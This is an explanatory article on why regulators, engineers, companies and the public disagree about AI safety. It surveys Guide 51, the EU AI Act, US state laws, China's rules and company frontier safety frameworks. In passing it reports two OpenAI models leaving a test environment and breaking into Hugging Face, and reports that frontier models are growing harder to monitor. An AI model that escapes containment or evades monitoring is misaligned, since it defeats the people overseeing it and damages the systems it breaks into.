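# Why regulators, engineers and the public disagree about AI safety, and why no global standard exists

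## What safety, risk and standards mean

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Four groups do most to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use: the regulators who write and enforce rules, the companies that build the systems, safety engineers trained in older industries such as car making, and the public that lives with the results. They apply different tests, and no internationally agreed standard settles which is right. They disagree about evidence and values, and they use the same few words, especially "safe", in different senses.

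### Safety as tolerable risk

Outside AI, "safety" has a settled technical meaning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are worldwide federations of national standards bodies. They publish a joint guide for people who draft safety standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. It defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards are in place. Tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society".

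A town swimming pool shows how these terms fit together. Deep water is the hazard and drowning is the harm. A fence, a shallow end and a lifeguard lower the risk, and the chance of drowning that remains is the residual risk. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a company, regulator or society has said it will accept. If the council is content to open the pool with the residual risk, that risk is within its tolerance. An engineer could measure how many people use the diving board each summer, how many are hurt and how badly. Two councillors could accept every figure and still vote differently on whether to keep the board, because one thinks the fun justifies an occasional broken wrist and the other does not.

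The definition therefore combines a question of fact (how likely and how severe the harm is) with a question of value (how much risk is too much), and technical knowledge can settle only the question of fact. ISO and IEC list cost-effectiveness among the things that can set the tolerable level, but it also depends on values. Adding safeguards until the next one costs more than the harm it prevents requires a price for a broken wrist or a death, and choosing that price is a value judgement. Values also enter earlier, in the choice of what counts as harm. ISO and IEC limit harm to injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, which does not obviously include an unfair refusal of a loan.

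The tolerable level of risk can also change over time and differ between settings. ISO and IEC tell drafters to review it when new technology or knowledge makes a safer product affordable, and they point out that people at work can be trained and equipped in ways that people at home cannot. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), the IEC's dictionary entry for systems that store electrical energy, notes that intolerable risk needs to be defined "case by case".

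ISO and IEC also observe that the general public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They call this a misunderstanding and advise drafters to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". But the public's view still matters, because ISO and IEC define tolerable risk by society's values, without specifying who speaks for society. Someone who wants no risk at all from a chatbot may misunderstand the technical meaning of "safe" and still be expressing a value that the definition is meant to include.

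### Terms for advanced AI

Under Guide 51, the designer works out who will use a product, what they will use it for and how they might foreseeably misuse it, then lists the hazards, estimates each risk and reduces it until it is tolerable. The first steps are hard for a general-purpose AI model, which has no single use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, keeps Guide 51's order. It argues that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without an intended use in mind, since the harms people accept in education differ drastically from those they accept in healthcare. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, takes nearly the opposite position. Its *We have no science of safe AI* calls for standards in proportion to what a model can do, whatever its use, because one model can operate in many high-stakes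 settings at once.

Much of the vocabulary for the most advanced systems follows capability:

- A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time.
- An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give the example of testing whether a language model can produce hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals.
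- A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as substantial help with making a weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards.
- A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

Other terms come from older industries. A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) notes that the international functional safety standard for road vehicles requires one. An *independent assessor* is a body outside the developer that tests a model or audits the developer's safety practices. *Incident reporting* is a duty or agreement to notify others when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm.

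### Laws, standards and company policies

Requirements for AI systems appear in four kinds of document, which carry very different weight.

| Document | Who writes it | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator acting under powers from one | Fines, orders to withdraw a product, sometimes prosecution |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body | Nothing directly, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
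| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | No penalty for ignoring the standard itself, but the maker has to prove by other means that the product meets the law |
| Company policy | The company, which can also rewrite it | Mainly damage to reputation, unless a law or contract makes the policy binding |

European law requires a bicycle helmet to protect the head, but leaves the details of the impact test to a harmonised standard. A helmet that meets the standard is legally presumed to comply with the law. A manufacturer with an unusual design may ignore the standard, but must then show that the helmet protects the head as the law requires. The procedure for showing compliance, with or without the standard, is called *conformity assessment*. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the same system.

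A standard records what people agreed on more than what they discovered. National bodies vote on the text, and a guide such as Guide 51 needs the approval of at least 75% of those voting. Even a voluntary standard can matter in court. Burton and colleagues explain that in English law, a manufacturer that meets the minimum standards of government or another relevant organisation can generally use that as evidence that it was not negligent. They found no such standards yet for autonomous systems, so it was unclear how much care a court would expect. They also suggest an intermediate option, an industry-wide code of practice that companies would adopt voluntarily. An auditor could qualify the annual report of a company that broke the code.

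### Narrow and broad meanings of "AI safety"

In its narrow use, "AI safety" means preventing catastrophes, such as someone using a model to build a biological weapon or people losing control of a highly capable system. In its broad use, it also means preventing biased decisions, privacy breaches and everyday malfunctions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that researchers often endorse the broad meaning but use the narrow one in their work. They quote one prominent group of AI researchers who describe "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that advanced systems threaten human survival or leave humanity permanently disempowered. The narrow meaning makes work on bias or misinformation look marginal to the field, even though that work plainly aims to reduce harm.

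Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad meaning because it explains what the field's recognised projects have in common, and because governments that want advice on "AI safety" call the people the label covers. They also reject the idea that AI safety is simply a branch of safety engineering, since that would exclude philosophical work on AI goals and proposals for licensing large models. Even the broad meaning largely leaves out questions about whether an institution has the right to use AI at all, or about justice for people already harmed. Their argument is persuasive about where the field's boundary lies, but less useful for deciding which harms an organisation with a fixed budget should work on, which is the choice governments have had to make.

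The British and American governments made their choices in 2025. Each had an *AI safety institute*, meaning a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever its current official name. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had given the UK institute a remit running from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. Fortune (2025) reported the government's statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and that its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had focused on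 security from the start. Hogarth's claim may be a fair description of the institute's work, but it is hard to reconcile with the remit Sunak set out.

"Security" is also used in different ways. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm in settings where nobody is attacking the system, so a terrorist's misuse of a model would be a security problem. The renamed British institute, however, still covers part of what that paper calls safety. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

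In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Two weeks later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) called the testing body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most AI developers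 use "superintelligence" only for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December.

### Three gaps between a system and its makers

People who agree on which harms matter may still be unable to say what a system should do or who is responsible when it goes wrong. Writing about driverless cars and medical software, Burton and colleagues described three gaps of this kind and attributed them all to unpredictable surroundings, the system's complexity, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

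The *semantic gap* is the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. One medical example is AI Clinician, an experimental advisory system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each four-hour window, it uses 48 variables to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The designers intend to cure the patient, but the system is specified to choose actions likely to move the patient towards higher-scoring states. Some of a patient's fluid losses never reach the electronic record, so the software may recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already has too much. Designers can narrow the gap by giving such a system less to do, but they lose some of its benefits.

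The *responsibility gap* concerns moral blame. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and understood enough to foresee it. Burton and colleagues describe a car's vision software that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian and then, in an almost identical video frame, as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. If the car hits that pedestrian, the passenger was not driving, and the engineers may have had no way to predict the misreading. They all contributed to the injury, but perhaps none of them had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. An engineer who skipped an obvious test would still be at fault, because negligent ignorance is no excuse. To narrow the gap, Burton and colleagues propose that technical, ethical and legal experts work through borderline situations during design, adjusting their judgements and principles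 until the two are consistent. More testing would not replace this work, because the experts must also decide how the car ought to behave.

The *liability gap* is the risk that nobody has to compensate a person harmed by an AI system. Under English law as Burton and colleagues described it in 2019, a hospital must compensate a patient injured by the negligence of a doctor it employs. Software is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so the hospital is not liable for the software's errors in the same way. A doctor who reasonably follows bad advice from a system like AI Clinician has not been negligent either. A claim against the manufacturer requires proof of fault or a defect, which is difficult when a system learns and changes after sale. The patient may therefore bear the loss. The gap also gives employers a legal reason to replace staff with machines, even where the machines are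 more dangerous. Burton and colleagues propose that the law treat the system as an employee, solely to make its user liable. Parliament had already made insurers liable for automated vehicles under a separate law in 2018.

### Divisions within the groups

None of the four groups holds a single, consistent view. In the American government, Lutnick's department houses CAISSI, but officials there have recently had to report informally to a White House office as well. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the resulting concerns about the body's independence. Companies racing to build more capable systems also employ people who warn about where the race leads. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI, Giella reports. Members of the public who want chatbots to carry no risk still drive cars and take medicines that carry some risk.

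Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics are also divided, though their papers rarely attack the other field and mostly don't engage with it. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, which has concentrated on injustice and on harms already happening. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. That figure includes technical papers that had no occasion to mention the other field. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side. The study also found that the fields share core worries about transparency, whether others can reproduce results, and weak governance.

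The groups also overlap and work together. Kasirzadeh works at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. *Mind the Gaps* has six authors: an engineer at the car-parts maker Bosch, a hospital researcher, two computer scientists, a lawyer and a philosopher.

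## What regulators require of AI developers

Regulators work under constraints that mostly don't apply to companies and engineers. They must put a safety duty in writing before anyone can break it, and the same wording must cover careful and careless firms. Officials must be able to check compliance, and their decisions must hold up in court. A rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities, keep the results and submit them by a fixed date is much easier to enforce than a rule that no model may ever cause a disaster. The second rule would be easy to write, but officials could prove a breach only after a disaster. This difference is the main reason AI laws prescribe procedures more often than outcomes.

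The prospect of a court case also gives regulators a reason to require documents. The European Commission's *Article 101*, an annotated text of the AI Act's rule on fines for developers of general-purpose models, allows a fine only for an intentional or negligent breach. The Commission, the EU's executive, must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Officials who expect that scrutiny need a record of what the developer knew and did, which compulsory documents provide.

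European legislators moved another duty in this direction in 2026. The AI Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires them only to take measures that support such "AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any individual's level. The legislators' stated reasons included the burden on small firms. The new duty is weaker but easier to check, because an inspector can more easily establish that a training course took place than that it worked.

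### Risk tiers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. "High-risk" systems must meet detailed requirements before companies can sell them. These include stand-alone tools for sensitive decisions in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Lighter duties require that chatbot users know they are dealing with AI and that deepfakes carry labels. Most other systems face almost no duties under the Act, and general-purpose models have separate rules.

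Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even this ban relies partly on procedure. A *provider*, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, breaks the rule if such images are the system's purpose. The provider of an ordinary image generator breaks it only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The legislators expect the safeguards to match the state of the art and to prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce it, but do not require them to block every such image.

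The high-risk tier has the longest list of duties. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must follow the risk-management rule, reproduced as amended in the European Commission's *Article 9*. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and revise the estimates with data gathered after sale. It must reduce each risk through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for what it cannot eliminate, and give employers the information they need. Before sale, it must test the software against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Other articles add duties on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

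The residual risk after these measures must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article does not set a level or say who decides. For a hiring tool, the provider decides first, because biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone uses that can require an outside assessor. A national authority can dispute that decision later, but it has to challenge the company's reasoning because the Act contains no figure to compare the risk with. The rule also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the values of society, and the AI Act leaves a private firm to interpret those values, though a regulator can challenge its interpretation.

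Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists the Act's maximum fines: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority. Large companies face whichever figure is higher, and small ones whichever is lower.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, so the Act regulates it largely by capability. All providers of such models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with *systemic risk* have additional duties. This risk is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely through the market or society. *Article 55*, reproduced by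 the Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it themselves, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model secure.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. Regulators can check this threshold and apply it equally to every firm, but it is a poor proxy for danger because the most advanced models keep improving. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have the heavier duties. In a 2025 statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to revise it.

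Article 55 does not explain how to assess a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies a procedure. Independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety chapter, and companies choose whether to sign. A signatory commits to these steps:

1. It lists the systemic risks that the model could pose. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation.
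2. It writes scenarios for each risk, runs evaluations, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a percentage range paired with a sum in euros, or just a word such as "moderate".
3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined and justified in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do.
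4. It allows a safety margin for error, for example because tests may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or because users may get round the safeguards.
5. It goes ahead only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model as necessary, and repeats the assessment.
6. Before release it completes a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

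The Code therefore requires a company to have a rule for acceptable risk but, as CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out, lets the company decide how much risk to accept. A company could still relax a tier before a release, because signatories may update their frameworks if they record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The AI Office would then have the company's explanation on file. CSET therefore overstates the protection from fixing criteria in advance when it says that a company cannot then adjust them to suit a particular release.

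Signing also does not create a presumption of conformity, although CSET wrote in 2025 that it would. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Omnibus states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Only a harmonised standard would do that. Signatories get a recognised way of showing compliance, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that declines to sign, as Meta announced it would, has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

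### Dates and enforcement

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, reports 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The law firm Cooley compares the old and new timetables, and the Omnibus itself gives the dates now in force:

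| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models; duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks on output from generators already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
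| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and providers may keep selling new copies of the same type. The maker of the applicant-ranking tool could therefore avoid the requirements indefinitely by launching it before December 2027 without significantly changing its design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

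The Commission can now evaluate a general-purpose AI model, restrict its availability and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office soon used these new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

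The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of supervising most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

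### American state laws

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but several states have passed their own laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

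A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, and must follow it, but the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

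New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have let a court judge the release itself, regardless of the developer's paperwork, but it gave developers no standard for predicting what a judge would call unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, prescribes procedures instead. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

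Illinois followed in 2026 and added independent checks on developers' main disclosures. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, identifies three elements that the state laws broadly share: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and accountability through audits. Illinois added the audits, however, so the laws have less in common than the list suggests. Lehane argues that states can create a national standard in practice by copying one another, and that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Uniform rules help regulators treat firms alike, and they also suit a company that would prefer to satisfy one short list of duties. But if every state copied the same text, none would find out whether a stricter rule works better.

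### China's rules

China mainly regulates AI services offered to its public, and focuses on what those services produce. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. Providers must prevent their services from producing content that incites subversion of the state, harms national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads harmful falsehoods. They must also act against discrimination, respect privacy and intellectual property, and keep children from becoming dependent on the service. European and Chinese officials could agree on much of this second group of duties. The political prohibitions reflect a disagreement about what counts as harm, which better evidence about AI would not resolve.

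In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for these assessments in February 2024, which include figures not found in the European or American laws. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

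An official can check figures such as a model's pass rate in an afternoon. But a pass rate measures how a model answers a list of questions, and a high score gives little information about how much the model could help a determined attacker. China's binding rules deal much less with catastrophe than California's do. China addresses loss of control and help with weapons mainly in non-binding guidance, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Since that month, it has also required providers to label AI-generated content.

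The regimes differ most in the harm they target:

| Regime | What it regulates | Main harms | Evidence it demands | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices | Damage to health, safety and fundamental rights | Risk management records, tests against preset thresholds, conformity assessment | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market |
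| EU, models with systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale harm, including weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control | Evaluations, incident reports and, for signatories of the Code, a framework and model reports | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal |
| California and New York | Frontier models of large developers | Mass casualties or damage above $1 billion | Published framework, reports on models, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York up to $3 million for repeats |
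| China | Generative AI services open to the public | Prohibited political content, social disorder, discrimination, breaches of privacy | Security assessment, registration of the algorithm, test pass rates | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension, fines under other laws |

### What officials think and know

Researchers have rarely surveyed the officials who write or enforce these laws. The best evidence on officials more generally comes from local officials in the US and is several years old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Across the survey, 72%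 favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

Some 52% of the officials said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, against 30% who would. The shift in opinion may have had causes other than ChatGPT. Most of the officials also did not expect to make such decisions in the next few years, so their answers are weak evidence of what specialists in Brussels or Sacramento think. The answers still suggest one reason why procedural rules appeal to politicians. A councillor can favour a duty to test for safety without knowing what a good test would be, because the law leaves that question to someone else.

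In the EU, oversight of AI developers falls largely to the AI Office, which has skilled staff but too few of them. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter praised the staff in 2025, but wrote that because of constant urgent deadlines, nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a safety unit of 100 people. The evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The legislators acknowledged the problem in the Omnibus, which calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

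### Whether the laws reward paperwork

Critics object that a company can satisfy such laws by producing good documents about a dangerous model. The Code gives them some grounds, because it lets the developer choose the tiers, run most of the tests, describe the risk in a single word and conclude that the result is acceptable. Outsiders can seldom check the reasoning, since signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their letter, which calls on the EU to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power itself.

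An incident in July 2026 strengthened this objection. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then, providers of models with systemic risk had been required for almost a year to report serious incidents. Yet Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking these rules, so the episode is a poor test of the present regime, but it does show that a reporting duty achieves little when nobody can enforce it.

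Defenders of the laws reply that enforcement starts with documents. Once a company has written down why its model is safe, officials can test its claims, and false or misleading information can itself lead to a fine. The AI Office can demand access to the model and compare its behaviour with the report. It can also ask for many more samples of test results than the five that signatories provide, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers who know that a report is wrong. CSET found that in 2025 frontier companies had almost universally left their acceptable level of risk undefined, and judged the Code significantly more rigorous than the best existing practice.

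The reply is sound about the law's design, but it depends on the regulator having the staff and the will to test what it receives. Uuk reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent incidents. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and how each company had changed its safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, the companies' own test results will be less reliable, and officials who only read the files will be unable to tell.

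## What frontier AI companies count as safe enough

The frontier safety frameworks that Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice now call for began as voluntary company policies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Under these policies, a model generally counts as safe enough to release if its developer has checked it for a short list of dangerous abilities and either ruled them out or added safeguards that the developer judges sufficient.

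### Why the companies want to judge for themselves

A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, and it chooses the training and safeguards that largely determine how dangerous the model is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a model can help with a biological weapon depends on the safeguards around it and how well its developer tested it. On this view, developers have the best information about the risk and the most power to reduce it.

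The companies also argue that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, because its most accurate tests changed so often that getting board approval beforehand was impractical. A statute would keep a list of tests in place for much longer. The EU's fixed computing threshold has the same problem. But these examples only support rules that can be updated quickly, and a well-staffed regulator could update them too.

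Frameworks also concentrate on a few capabilities that could cause mass harm. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity. OpenAI prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Irreversibility matters because nobody can recall a released pathogen the way a company can correct a chatbot's rude answers. The "measurable" criterion is a weakness, because a danger that nobody can yet measure may still be severe.

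The most disputed part of the case is the argument from competition. Amodei argues that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says a careful company at the frontier can instead start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. This argument gives a developer a reason to release a model that it would hold back if it had no rivals. However, every developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, even though they cannot all be the most careful.

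### From a list of risks to a release

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI first chooses three risk domains: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It then sets two capability thresholds for each. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones.

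Staff then run evaluations, starting with tests that they can easily repeat for each model. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal duties, some of these tests can help show that a model has not crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. Staff therefore also consider experts' attempts to misuse the model, and sometimes slower tests by outsiders, before they reach an overall judgement. A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards against misuse, and security to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone they designate approves or rejects the recommendation.

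OpenAI used this procedure in August 2026 on Astra, then an unreleased model. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out, and announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It moved the model into isolated test environments, monitored its reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name, so crossing even the highest threshold leads to more safeguards, not a permanent ban.

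### The biological weapons threshold at three companies

Most frameworks cover biological weapons. The table compares the policies in force in December 2026 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026).

| Policy | Ability that calls for extra protection | Main protections | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Significant help for people with, say, a science degree to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters that block dangerous requests, vetting of users exempt from them, rewards for finding weaknesses, security against theft | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy |
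| OpenAI, version 2 | Meaningful help for people with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision |
| Google, version 3.1 | A "critical capability level", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards | Safeguards against misuse, and a security standard for the weights | Google's internal governance bodies |

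Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern nearly the same kind of person, but Anthropic's is met only if a model helps that person use the weapon as well as obtain it. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A developer that instead compared each model with last month's would nearly always find only a small increase in danger.

The companies also disagree about theft. Since May 2025, Anthropic's security standard for this level has not covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting round the safeguards, than through theft. Google, by contrast, added protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states in April 2026, according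 to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The analysis welcomes the change but calls Google's new section on governance thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

The plans are least definite for entirely new weapons, which could do the most harm. Anthropic's higher threshold applies when a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, enabling a well-funded team to develop a weapon with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, but it plans only to extend its own existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers similar abilities, but the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out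 that OpenAI had not specified what it would do if a model reached that level.

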